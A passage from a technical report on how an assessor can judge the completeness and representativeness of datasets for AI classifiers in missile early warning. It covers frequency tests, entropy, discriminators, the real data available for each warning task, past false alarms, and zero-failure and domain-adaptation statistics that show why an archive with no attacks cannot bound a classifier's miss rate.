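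That conclusion seems too generous. The altered copies contain no new lightning strikes, and the team's entropy analysis suggested that they redistributed existing information without making the images more complex. Builders of a warning dataset could also fill a PCA plot by stretching and rotating a few dozen recorded launches, so an assessor should first ask for the plot of the original recordings.

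### Comparing frequencies

A dataset can cover the whole domain and still have the wrong proportions. To test representativeness, the assessor needs a reference distribution, meaning a trustworthy estimate of how often each condition occurs in operation. The assessor can then do most of the comparison with two standard statistical tests.

The chi-square test applies to categories. Suppose weather records give the four cloud states shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. An archive of 200 launches should then contain about 80, 60, 40 and 20 of them, but it contains 100, 60, 30 and 10. For each state, the assessor squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The results are 5, 0, 2.5 and 5, for a total of 12.5. With four categories, chance alone would produce a total above 7.8 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the archive probably does not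 match the reference. It has too many launches under clear skies, perhaps because test crews wait for good weather.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is for continuous measurements, such as how long a motor burns. For each possible burn time, the assessor calculates what share of the archive's launches had a shorter burn, and does the same for the reference. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 100 launches, a gap of more than about 0.14 would be unusual. If 70 per cent of the archive's motors burned for less than three minutes, against 50 per cent in the reference, the gap would be at least 0.20 and the archive would fail.

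Both tests have weaknesses that matter here:

- A small archive passes too easily. With 20 launches in the same proportions as the 200 above, the chi-square total is only 1.25.
- Both tests assume independent events. If two satellites record every launch and the builders count each recording, a total of 5, which is a pass, becomes 10, which is a failure.
- Testing one parameter at a time can miss bad combinations. The archive might have the right share of cloudy launches and the right share of dawn launches, but no cloudy launches at dawn.

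Choosing the reference is harder. EASA's contractors faced this problem with VoxCrim, a set of 8,338 voice recordings from 400 speakers on French television and radio. They imagined using it to train a system that compares a suspect's voice with a recording. The reference could be everyone in France, since anyone might become a suspect, or the prison population, since the system is meant to identify criminals. They chose everyone in France because using the prison population could build discrimination into the system.

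They then divided each group's share of the dataset by its share of the population, so a score of 1 meant a perfect match. Men scored 1.51 and women 0.53. Middle-aged adults scored 2.8 and teenagers zero. The dataset failed, but its scores would have been different against the prison population. The team could not have used a statistical test to decide which reference population was right.

The assessor of a warning dataset faces a similar choice of reference. One option is the mix of events that the sensors record in peacetime, which is available from the records. Another is the mix they would record in a crisis, when states might disperse their mobile launchers, stop announcing tests or fire conventional missiles. The crisis mix is arguably the one that matters, but the assessor would have to assemble it from a handful of past crises and much guesswork.

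There may also be no reference data to test a dataset against. The contractors examined ROSE, a set of farm photographs for training weed-killing robots, and found that it covered four of the 48 families of spreading weeds in a European survey. They could not check whether the four families appeared in the right proportions, because they found no count of weeds in Europe. They suggested narrowing the ODD to the weeds that the dataset covered adequately.

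The age of the records also affects representativeness. The contractors used a draft international standard that scores age as the share of records within a required age range. If 1,800 of the 3,000 launch events date from the period of the current sensors and missiles, the score is 0.6. The assessor should then run the frequency tests on those 1,800 events as well as on the full archive.

### Entropy and similarity

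Some measures need no outside reference, so they are convenient but limited in what they can show. Entropy measures how evenly a dataset is spread over its categories. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all categories, where *p* is each category's share of the data. A dataset with equal numbers of launches from twelve missile classes would have the maximum entropy for twelve classes, log₂ 12, or about 3.58. A lower score means that some classes have more launches than others.

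A high score is evidence of balance, which can conflict with representativeness. If one missile class accounts for half of all real launches, a representative archive should be unbalanced. Developers often want a balanced training set so that the model sees enough rare cases, but the test set should still match the proportions seen in operation. EASA's contractors found no standard method for reconciling the two and concluded that experts would have to agree on a compromise.

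The contractors also calculated the entropy within individual images, which reflects how varied the pixels are. Two ROSE teams had used different kinds of camera, but their photographs had similar entropy, so the contractors thought a model trained on one team's data might work fairly well on the other's. They did not test this, and the inference is weak because images of quite different things can have equally varied pixels. For example, two infrared sensors could produce recordings of equal entropy but respond differently to sunlight on cloud.

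Similarity measures compare two datasets, for instance by checking whether each event in one has close neighbours in the other. The contractors tried one on speech, using neural networks to turn each recording into a list of numbers. They first compared two identical sets of three recordings, which should have scored 1. Three runs gave 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66, apparently because the network produced different numbers each time. A second network gave 0.96. Comparing three recordings with three others took ten minutes on a laptop, and they did not apply the method to the aviation data.

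The failure of that measure does not rule out simpler ones for infrared tracks, which already consist of numbers. But it shows why the assessor should run a simple check, comparing a dataset with itself, before trusting any similarity score.

### The discriminator

A discriminator is a second model that classifies events as inside or outside the domain. It can use all the measurements together, so it may detect an unusual combination that tests on single parameters would miss. The builders collect real events from inside the domain and others from outside it, such as corrupted recordings or data from a retired sensor. They train the discriminator on some of each and test it on the rest.

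Suppose the test accepts 970 of 1,000 in-domain events and rejects 940 of 1,000 out-of-domain events. The assessor can then use these rates to interpret the test's results on new data. If it rejects 12 per cent of a new batch of launches, rather than the 3 per cent or so expected for in-domain data, the batch probably differs from the domain, and an analyst should look at the rejected events. The 94 per cent rejection rate is less reliable than the 97 per cent acceptance rate, because it was measured only on the kinds of out-of-domain data that the builders thought to include.

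The same model can monitor inputs during operation and warn the user when one is unlike anything in the ODD. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, states that performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if the inputs fit the distribution identified during development.

Looking inside the classifier is another way to test a dataset. EASA's contractors measured what share of a network's artificial neurons responded strongly to each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The validation and test sets produced almost identical patterns, which suggested that the two sets were alike. At some settings, images the network misread activated more neurons than average, so unusual activity might help identify difficult inputs. The result depended heavily on the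 threshold for a strong response, and the team warned that choosing it takes expertise.

### Why the verdict is left to experts

MLEAP's contractors reviewed more than 80 references and found no method that could measure completeness or representativeness on its own. They described the information from all the methods they tested as "fuzzy". They found it fairly easy to compare two datasets, but said that judging one dataset against the real world remained "an open challenge".

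Their trial of Cleanlab, a commercial tool with a free version, shows why they wanted people to check the output. Cleanlab flagged 3,445 possible problems among 60,000 MNIST images, including 2,602 outliers and 120 wrong labels. Some of the flagged images were mislabelled, but others were only hard to read or had confused the model. When the team replaced a classifier that was 97 per cent accurate with one that was 75 per cent accurate, most of the images Cleanlab flagged were clear but difficult for the weaker model. On the aircraft photographs it reported three labelling errors, all of them false alarms, but this test was unfair because the team had to run the tool on images that the model had trained on.

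The contractors recommend combining several tests and having experts interpret them case by case. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice about the project, says that the final report will support the agency's rulemaking on AI, so applicants should probably expect this approach to last. The approach suits aviation, where experts have watched millions of flights and can often tell whether a gap in the data matters. Experts on missile warning know the sensors and the test launches equally well, but none of them has seen the sensor record of a nuclear attack, so their judgement about the attack half of the domain has never been checked against one.

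### Running the tests with no attack examples

Most of the tests will still produce a result when the attack class is empty, and some of those results could be mistaken for a pass.

| Test | What it needs besides the archive | Result with no attack examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cell counting and pattern search | A written ODD with bands | Runs, and reports the whole attack class as empty |
| Principal component analysis | Nothing | Runs, but cannot show where attacks would lie |
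| Chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests of launch conditions | A known distribution for each condition | Run for benign events only |
| Chi-square test of the share of attacks | An expected frequency of attacks | No valid test, because no record supplies the frequency |
| Entropy of the attack and non-attack labels | Nothing | Runs, and gives zero |
| Similarity of training and test sets | Nothing | Runs, and can pass because both sets lack attacks |
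| Discriminator | Real data from inside and outside the domain | Runs for benign events; nobody can check that it accepts attacks |

Inventing an expected frequency for attacks does not make the chi-square test useful. Suppose a committee decides that one event in a million will be part of an attack. An archive of 100,000 events should then contain 0.1 attack events. Having none adds only 0.1 to the chi-square statistic, so the archive passes easily. The absence of attacks would not be a significant mismatch until the archive held nearly four million events. Even then, the result would depend entirely on the committee's guess, and statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in every category before they trust the test.

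A more serious problem is that the discriminator may well reject a real attack as out of domain if the builders train it on benign events alone, since a salvo of hundreds of missiles would look like nothing in its training data. Used as a monitor, it would then signal operators to disregard the classifier during the one event the classifier was built to recognise. The builders could loosen the discriminator until it accepted simulated attacks, but this would show only that it accepts the simulator's output. Testing directly whether it would accept a real attack requires a recording of one.

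## Listing the real data that exist and the data that do not

An assessor should ask for a separate data inventory for each warning task, because an archive that suits one task can be useless for another. A rocket motor burns in much the same way whether the missile carries a nuclear warhead or a dummy, so a test launch is a fair example for a model that only has to detect launches.

### Detecting a launch

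Detection has by far the most data. American sensors detected and tracked over 6,000 missile launches in 2025, or about 16 a day, according to Whiting's 2026 statement to the Senate, *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*. In July 2025, the general in charge of Space Operations Command said that its missile-warning crews had tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years (Grim, *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*). The satellites can also detect explosions, fires and plane crashes, and the constellation supplies data on thousands of non-missile events every year, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

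Whiting's total averages 500 a month, about 90 times the rate implied by the ratio Sodders reported in 2023. More wars might explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it.

Differences in definition probably explain much of the rest. Under Strategic Instruction 534-16, as Hayes quotes it, a missile event can be a ballistic missile, a surface-to-air missile, an anti-ballistic missile, a space launch or an object re-entering from space. A count using that definition could include any air-defence missile bright enough to detect, whereas a count of long-range missiles alone would be tiny. Hayes also found no current public figure for how many events the crews detect and dismiss each day, so an outsider cannot check whether a training set has the right share of dismissed events.

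Space launches add more examples. China alone made nearly 100 in a year, according to *Remarks by CSO Gen. Chance Saltzman* (Saltzman, 2026), and a space rocket looks a lot like a long-range missile in its first minutes of flight. Strategic Command's categories for planned domestic and cooperative launches would make useful labels, because they record what the operators knew in advance. The sensors will probably detect both Type 1 and Type 2 launches, but only Type 1 launches could become reportable events. Type 3 launches are sounding or research rockets, which the sensors might detect but are not expected to. The types cover only announced launches, so most Chinese and Russian launches, and any attack, would have no type.

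### Identifying the missile and predicting its path

According to CSIS, the US National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps a catalogue of the infrared and electromagnetic signatures of missiles and aircraft. Such a catalogue will be fullest for missiles that states fire often. Recent wars have supplied many short- and medium-range launches, but intercontinental missiles fly only in tests, and the United States tests its Minuteman III only a few times a year. A new missile may have no recorded flights even after it has been unveiled. Whiting mentions the DF-61, an intercontinental missile that China unveiled in September 2025.

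Identifying a missile's class does not establish what it carries. In November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warheads were not nuclear, and Moscow had notified Washington shortly beforehand. A nuclear-armed Oreshnik would have produced the same plume. Russia launched the missile from Kapustin Yar, a test range, so a model that had learned to treat launches from test ranges as tests would have misclassified this attack.

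Unlike the other tasks, path prediction does not require anyone to label tracks by hand, because where the missile lands shows the correct answer. But a missile intercepted in flight never reaches its impact point, and defenders in recent wars have intercepted a large share of the missiles.

Test flights are also not always typical of attacks. In its tests through 2024, North Korea fired its intercontinental missiles almost straight up so they would land in nearby sea. Those tracks show how the motors perform, but none follows the long, flat path of an attack on North America. Whiting warns of Chinese glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way down, and of a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a weapon briefly into orbit so it can approach from any direction and evade early warning radars. An American general told the BBC in 2025 that China and Russia have both tested such orbital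 systems (BBC's *'Sparring in space'*), but there are presumably very few flights to learn from.

### Sizing a salvo

Missile launches are usually single events, according to *First Warning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the warning crews during Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. The crews called the volume that night unprecedented. JINSA's *Iran’s Missile Launches Have Fallen Sharply Since Start of War, Data Shows* gives a count more than three times as high for the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Space War's *Israel military says Iran fired nearly 30 missiles since Sunday* reports a smaller exchange after the April truce.

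| Attacker and date | Ballistic missiles reported | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, January–February 1991 | About 90 | Six weeks |
| Iran, January 2020 | More than a dozen | One night |
| Iran, April 2024 | About 120, with 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones | One night |
| Iran, October 2024 | About 200 | One evening |
| Iran, June 2025 | Over 500 | 12 days |
| Iran, 28 February 2026 | 428 | One day |
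| Iran, June 2026 | Close to 30 | One night |

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, puts the number of missiles Iran fired in four waves between 2024 and 2026 at 2,200 to 2,400 (FDD (2026)). The range shows that even this count is an estimate. Public counts of the 2026 war at least look compatible. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* cites reports of more than 500 ballistic missiles by the fourth day, which fits JINSA's finding that the firing rate collapsed after the first day.

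The 428 missiles of 28 February 2026 were launched over a whole day, at an average of one every three and a half minutes. An attack with 400 intercontinental missiles in ten minutes would average one every second and a half. The builders therefore have to say how close together launches must be to count as one salvo. A limit of one day would make the 428 missiles a single event, fairly close to the largest band in the launch grid, "more than 500 missiles", while a limit of ten minutes might split them into 20 or 30 much smaller events.

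Duplicate reports can also distort the count. Strategic Command uses the term "double release" for reporting one missile under two track numbers. Its communications system also sends event data twice, over a fast path and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy. An archive of raw messages could therefore show one launch as two, and the error would be hardest to spot in a dense salvo.

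The largest known salvo of strategic missiles was a Soviet test in August 1991, when the submarine *Novomoskovsk* fired all 16 of its missiles in under four minutes. A Russian submarine fired four in a 2018 test. American satellites presumably recorded both tests. These are better examples of how a submarine would fire in a nuclear war than any launches in the Middle East, but each involved one submarine and one type of missile.

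### Assessing an attack

A model for attack assessment has no positive examples to train on. The theatre salvos might seem like a substitute, because they were real attacks and observers judged them to be attacks in real time. A model trained to separate these salvos from test launches would have hundreds of missiles in each class.

A model trained on these salvos would probably learn the wrong pattern. Most of the salvos came from one country, which fired shorter-range missiles at targets in its own region, so the model could score highly using launch region alone. The crews also had information that the sensors did not record. Schiess (2026), in *FY27 NATIONAL SECURITY SPACE PROGRAMS*, confirms that the Space Force warned of the missiles Iran fired at Al-Udeid Air Base in Qatar on 23 June 2025. An officer told the BBC that, unlike with most launches, the crews had heard about this one in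 advance. Before the April 2024 attack, they also knew that Iran had promised to retaliate for an Israeli air strike.

A public list by the FDD's Long War Journal (2026) gives the date, the type and number of missiles, the reported target and the supposed motive for each Iranian operation since January 2024. The first entry covers about 15 missiles fired at Iraq and Syria in response to a killing in Damascus and a terrorist attack in the Iranian city of Kerman. A satellite could supply the first few of these details but not the motive, so tracking data alone can't fully explain an attack.

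There is also a record of human assessments that found no attack. When American warning staff cannot dismiss an event, they hold increasingly serious conferences. Hayes cites a 1985 thesis by Barbara Marsh, which found that routine conferences more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, while conferences to evaluate a possible threat increased fourfold. Only six events led to a threat assessment conference. If the underlying data survive, these six would be excellent test cases for false alarms, since each one misled trained people for a while, but they could not be used to test whether a model would recognise an attack.

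Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that each nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, so a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals. Collecting data on more conventional wars does little to answer this objection.

### Confirming a nuclear detonation

Real recordings exist for the task of detecting nuclear explosions. Nuclear states carried out more than 500 explosions in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980. An explosion in the air gives off two flashes of light in quick succession because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball, and this pattern is hard to mistake for anything else. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* explains that American satellites look for a bright flash together with an electromagnetic pulse and ionising radiation. GPS satellites now carry the sensors.

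Satellites recorded only a small share of the nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. The United States launched its first Vela satellites, which carried nuclear detonation detectors, in October 1963, after it and the Soviet Union had stopped atmospheric testing. The satellites could therefore record only French and Chinese tests, and by September 1979 they had detected 41 tests that other evidence confirmed. China carried out the last atmospheric test in October 1980. No detector now in orbit has recorded a nuclear explosion in the air, so a dataset built from the old tests would struggle to meet EASA's requirements that data be timely and that the sensors used in development and operation be similar.

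One case has no agreed label. On 22 September 1979, a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts thought it was. An annotator would have to mark the flash as uncertain or leave it out.

Benign examples are easier to find. Meteors that explode in the atmosphere produce bright flashes, and the US government has released data on hundreds of them. The largest in recent decades, over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, released roughly as much energy as 440,000 tons of TNT. An article in War on the Rocks describes the probability of a false alarm in the detection system as extremely low but not zero. It also describes a "silent sensor syndrome", in which the ground software misses real events because it requires detections from several sensors before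 it reports anything. An archive of reports would lack the events that only one sensor detected, so the builders should ask for the raw signals instead.

A few recordings exist of missile flights that ended in nuclear explosions. In May 1962 the American submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which exploded over the Pacific. China fired a nuclear-armed missile across its own territory in October 1966, and the Soviet Union carried out several such tests. All of these tests took place before the first Defense Support Program satellite went into orbit in November 1970, so no modern warning satellite recorded them.

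### Attack conditions missing from the archive

A large strategic salvo is the most obvious gap, but an attack would probably differ from the archive in at least three other ways.

A real attack would come from wartime positions, but American test missiles normally fly from Vandenberg in California. The US Air Force has never flown a Minuteman to full range from an operational silo. In 1965 it launched one from a silo in South Dakota with about seven seconds' worth of propellant, and later attempts in North Dakota failed. Russia has fired some missiles from Dombarovsky, a base that also has missiles on duty, so the difference between test and wartime positions is smaller for Russian launches. If there are no recordings of launches from a silo field, the data don't determine how a classifier will respond to one.

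An attacker might also use deception. War on the Rocks gives the example of an enemy who persuades American operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. The enemy might also cause false alarms beforehand, so that operators hesitate over a real one. Archives contain some accidental deception. In 1991 Iraq's modified Scud missiles tended to break up as they came down, and defenders had trouble telling the warhead from the debris. States also test decoys on their own missiles. But a state with an effective trick has every reason to keep it out of tests that it knows rivals are recording, so more years of recording will not fill this gap.

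Finally, the attacker might damage the sensors first, and the 2026 war with Iran has probably added data on this case. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Iran struck radar systems at American bases in the Gulf, and General Whiting later confirmed that the strikes had hit key radars (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'*). The military may therefore have recordings of missile salvos from before and after it lost a radar. These would be valuable for testing a classifier with missing inputs, though the damage was regional and did not extend to the warning satellites.

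Whiting's Senate statement lists weapons that could affect satellites, including Chinese lasers and jammers and a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that Russia is developing. The closest real data on the Russian weapon come from Starfish Prime, a 1962 American nuclear test about 400 km above the Pacific that damaged several satellites. Ordinary breakdowns can supply some milder examples. Hayes recounts that burst water pipes caused significant outages at Strategic Command's headquarters in December 2010 and January 2011. But under the 2011 procedures, if the data lines or the main computers fail completely, sensor crews read out the event data by voice, so a classifier that expects a digital feed would receive nothing.

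Builders can find or stage some of these conditions separately, but there is no recording of them all occurring together, as they could in an attack.

### Three false alarms and the conditions behind them

The benign half of the domain has gaps too, and the history of false alarms is the best guide to them. (The 1979 alarm is a different kind of case, because exercise data caused it and the sensors had detected nothing.)

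On 5 October 1960 a new early warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported them as objects rising over the horizon in the direction of Norway. A radar measures distance by timing echoes, and normally treats each echo as the reply to its latest pulse. If it sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds, for example, radio waves can travel 12,000 km between pulses, enough for a round trip to an object 6,000 km away. The radar can't correctly measure distances beyond that. An echo from the moon, 386,000 km away, would arrive after 64 more pulses, and the radar would place the moon at 2,000 km, the remainder when 386,000 is divided by 6,000. The designers had not equipped the system to reject such echoes.

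Officers at NORAD doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York. No missiles arrived, and engineers changed the system to screen out the moon. Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. In popular versions, the computers reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, while other accounts describe a puzzle that the duty staff soon solved.

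The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from satellites that viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a plume would stand out against dark space. That night, sunlight reflecting off high cloud reached the sensor from the same direction, and the system reported one launch, then four more. The omitted condition was a combination of sun position and cloud state. A search of the launch grid should list such pairs.

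Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided that the alarm was probably false. According to Messmer, he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. His reasoning was sound that night, but it would be dangerous as a rule for a classifier, which would then label any small attack a false alarm. Messmer writes that Petrov did not report an incoming attack and later received a reprimand for not following protocol. Petrov said in interviews that he telephoned his superiors to report a false alarm and was reprimanded for not filling in the log. It is also unclear how much depended on him, because the Soviet command would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm the launches.

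On 25 January 1995 a Russian early warning radar detected a rocket climbing from the Norwegian coast. It was a four-stage Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than the research rockets usually launched there, and on radar its ascent and separating stages resembled those of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crew.

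Under the American scheme this would have been a Type 3 launch, which sensors are not expected to detect. The omission came partly from a gap in the data about known rockets and partly from a failure in delivering the launch schedule. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, towards the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some commentators call the incident the closest Russia has come to a mistaken launch, while others suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it to draw attention away from the war in Chechnya.

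Designers were able to add each of these conditions once they knew about it. If recordings survive, they belong in the test set of any new classifier, along with simulated variations such as other positions of the sun or larger research rockets. The table lists the recorded data and the gaps for each task.

| Task | Real data available | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Thousands of launches a year, and many more infrared events of other kinds | Launches from some wartime positions; damaged sensors; rare benign conditions |
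| Identifying the missile | Many flights of theatre missiles; a few tests a year for some long-range types | New missiles; the type of warhead, which the plume does not reveal |
| Predicting its path | Tracks with known impact points from tests and wars | Attack paths of missiles tested only on steep trajectories; glide and orbital weapons |
| Sizing a salvo | Theatre attacks of up to 428 missiles in a day; a test of 16 submarine missiles in under four minutes | Hundreds of long-range missiles within minutes, from several regions |
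| Assessing an attack | Conventional missile attacks; records of false alarms | Every example of a nuclear attack; deliberate deception |
| Confirming a nuclear detonation | 41 confirmed tests recorded by Vela satellites up to September 1979; hundreds of meteor flashes | Any nuclear explosion in the air recorded by current sensors; several explosions at once; explosions disguised as natural events |

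## What can be shown statistically when one class has no examples

An archive that contains no real nuclear attacks can still support strong claims about a model's false alarms, but it can't support any claim about missed attacks, however good the model is. The arithmetic behind this is short, and an assessor can use it to check any error rate the builders quote.

### Misses

If a classifier has a true miss rate of *p* and attacks are independent, its chance of detecting all of *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A classifier with a miss rate of 10 per cent would therefore have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of detecting ten attacks out of ten, so that result would be only weak evidence of a miss rate below 10 per cent.

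Statisticians set an upper limit on the miss rate by finding the rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5 per cent chance, and ruling out anything higher. If *p* is the miss rate and *n* is the number of cases tested, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. Once *n* is above about 30, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

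| Attacks, all detected | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | undefined |
| 1 | 95% | over 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The same equation gives the number of attacks needed to meet a target. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) gives it as *N* = ln(1 − *c*)/ln(1 − *p*), where *c* is the confidence and *p* is the miss rate. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the classifier would have to detect all 299 attacks in a test of 299. For 99 per cent confidence, it would have to detect all 459 in a test of 459.

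With no attacks in the record, (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 for any miss rate *p*. A perfect classifier is as likely to produce this empty record as one that misses every attack, so the upper limit on the miss rate is 100 per cent. Adding benign events does not lower this limit, because they do not appear in the equation.

The builders also could not count one attack with 400 missiles as 400 examples. The missiles would share the same weather, sensors and attack plan, so a classifier that got one wrong would probably get the rest wrong too.

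Ivrissimtzis and colleagues tested software that estimates shoppers' ages. Missing a minor is a legal problem, while stopping an adult is only a nuisance, so they set the threshold to catch every minor in the test set and then measured how many adults passed unchecked. In a simulation with 1,500 minors, the software had to stop anyone whose estimated age was below 25.1, and 77 per cent of adults passed. With 600 minors, a single outlier raised the threshold to 26.9.

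This approach would suit missile warning, where the two errors also have very different consequences. But it needs positive examples to set the threshold. If the test set contains no attacks, every threshold produces zero missed attacks, even one so high that the classifier never reports anything.

### False alarms

The formula also works for benign events, for which there are plenty of data. If a classifier handles 10,000 independent benign events without a false alarm, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3 in 10,000 events, though the true rate could be much lower. At 1,000 events a year, the limit is equivalent to 0.3 false alarms a year, or one every three years and four months.

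At that pace, 10,000 events are ten years' worth, so the annual limit is again 3 divided by 10, or 0.3. The limit depends on how many years of operation the archive represents. Recording six times as many events a year would not lower it, because the classifier would also face six times as many in operation. To show fewer than one false alarm a century, the builders would need 300 years' worth of events without an error. The first Defense Support Program satellite went into orbit 56 years ago, so even a complete American archive with no false alarms would leave a limit of about one every 19 years.

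Testing alone cannot realistically show that a system meets stricter targets. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure probability of one in a billion takes roughly three billion runs without a failure. At 1,000 events a year, that many runs would take three million years.

If the classifier raises a false alarm during the test, the builders will want to fix the fault and start again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the successes, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. This holds even though discarding the earlier record looks cautious. One false alarm in 10,000 events raises the upper limit on the false alarm rate from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000.

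Retraining the model on the event it got wrong and then rerunning the same 10,000 events would be worse, because the test would include an event the model was trained on. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantees unless it is carefully controlled.

### When the assumptions fail

These limits assume that failures occur independently of each other and with a constant probability each time the system has to act. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states these assumptions for components in cars, but warning data can violate both.

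In the Soviet alarm of 1983, the five reported launches were dependent events, because sunlight on cloud produced all of them. Suppose the 10,000 benign events came from 500 test campaigns, and events within a campaign were so similar that the classifier would get them all right or all wrong. The archive would then contain the equivalent of only 500 independent events. The limit would rise from 0.03 to 0.6 per cent per event, or up to six false alarms a year, and these would arrive in clusters.

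The false alarm rate can also vary with conditions. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, uses a separate failure probability for each type of situation. Suppose sun glare affected only 100 of the 10,000 events. The limit on the false alarm rate in glare would then be about 3 per cent, a hundred times the overall limit. If a new satellite orbit exposed half of all events to glare, the limit would rise from 0.3 false alarms a year to about 15.

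For a condition with no recorded events, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 100 per cent, as it is for the missed-attack rate. This applies to every empty cell in the benign half of the launch grid unless the builders can justify borrowing results from neighbouring cells. A crisis would probably move events into such cells, so a limit calculated from peacetime records is least reliable during a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

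### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statistics can produce an estimate even with no data. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what they believe about the miss rate, and updates it as data arrive. The driving framework uses a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* trials with *f* failures, the average of the updated distribution is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 299 attacks with no misses, that is 0.33 per cent. For no attacks, it is 50 per cent, the same as for a program that tosses a coin.

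A uniform prior is also only one way to express ignorance. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that different neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. After ten attacks with no misses, for example, the uniform prior gives an estimated miss rate of 8.3 per cent, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 4.5 per cent.

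Winkler and colleagues recommend putting all the available information into the prior, and say it is "better to be candid than conservative". A deliberately pessimistic figure can distort later calculations. If a planner entered the 100 per cent limit as the expected miss rate, the classifier would look useless, although the evidence does not show whether it is.

Engineers know a lot about rocket plumes and infrared sensors, and that knowledge can inform a prior estimate. But with no attacks to update on, the final estimate is the same as the prior. If one expert starts at 2 per cent and another at 40 per cent, there are no attack data to narrow the gap. An assessor should record such a figure as expert judgement, with the reasons for it, and keep it out of the test results.

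### Carrying results over from other launches

Builders can measure how well a model detects ordinary launches. If it detected 6,000 independent launches without a miss, the upper limit on its miss rate for launches of that kind would be 0.05 per cent. They will want to argue that this performance carries over to an attack.

Researchers in domain adaptation study when such arguments hold. They call the data that a model learned from the source domain, and the data it will face the target domain. The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who give the example of a spam filter trained on many people's email and then given to a new user. For a classifier *h*, their bound is:

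εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

Here εₜ(*h*) is the error rate on the target and εₛ(*h*) is the error rate on the source. The other two terms need more explanation.

- The distance *d* measures how different the two domains look to this kind of model. Take any two rules that the model could have learned, and compare how often they disagree on source data with how often they disagree on target data. Half of *d* is the largest gap that any pair of rules produces.
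- The joint error λ belongs to the single rule that does best on both domains together. It is that rule's source error plus its target error.

The proof compares *h* with the best joint rule, *h*\*. Whenever *h* is wrong about a target event, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the rules disagree on the target. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus ½*d*. When the rules disagree on a source event, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of *h*\*.

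If the source error is 1 per cent, ½*d* is 4 per cent and λ is 2 per cent, the target error is at most 7 per cent. For a warning classifier, the target has to be a mix in which attacks are common, because in the real mix they are so rare that a classifier could miss every one and still have a tiny overall error. If attacks make up half the target, an overall error of 7 per cent means that the classifier misses at most 14 per cent of them.

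| Term | Data needed to estimate it | Available for nuclear attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Labelled source events | Yes |
| Distance | Unlabelled events from both domains | No, only the source half |
| Joint error | Labelled events from both domains | No, only the source half |

To estimate the distance, Ben-David and colleagues train another classifier to tell source events from target events. If it does little better than chance, the domains are close. This requires unlabelled events from the target domain. The new user's inbox supplies enough of them, but there are no unlabelled recordings of nuclear attacks, so the distance there is unknown. Since ½*d* can be as high as 1, the bound is then 100 per cent.

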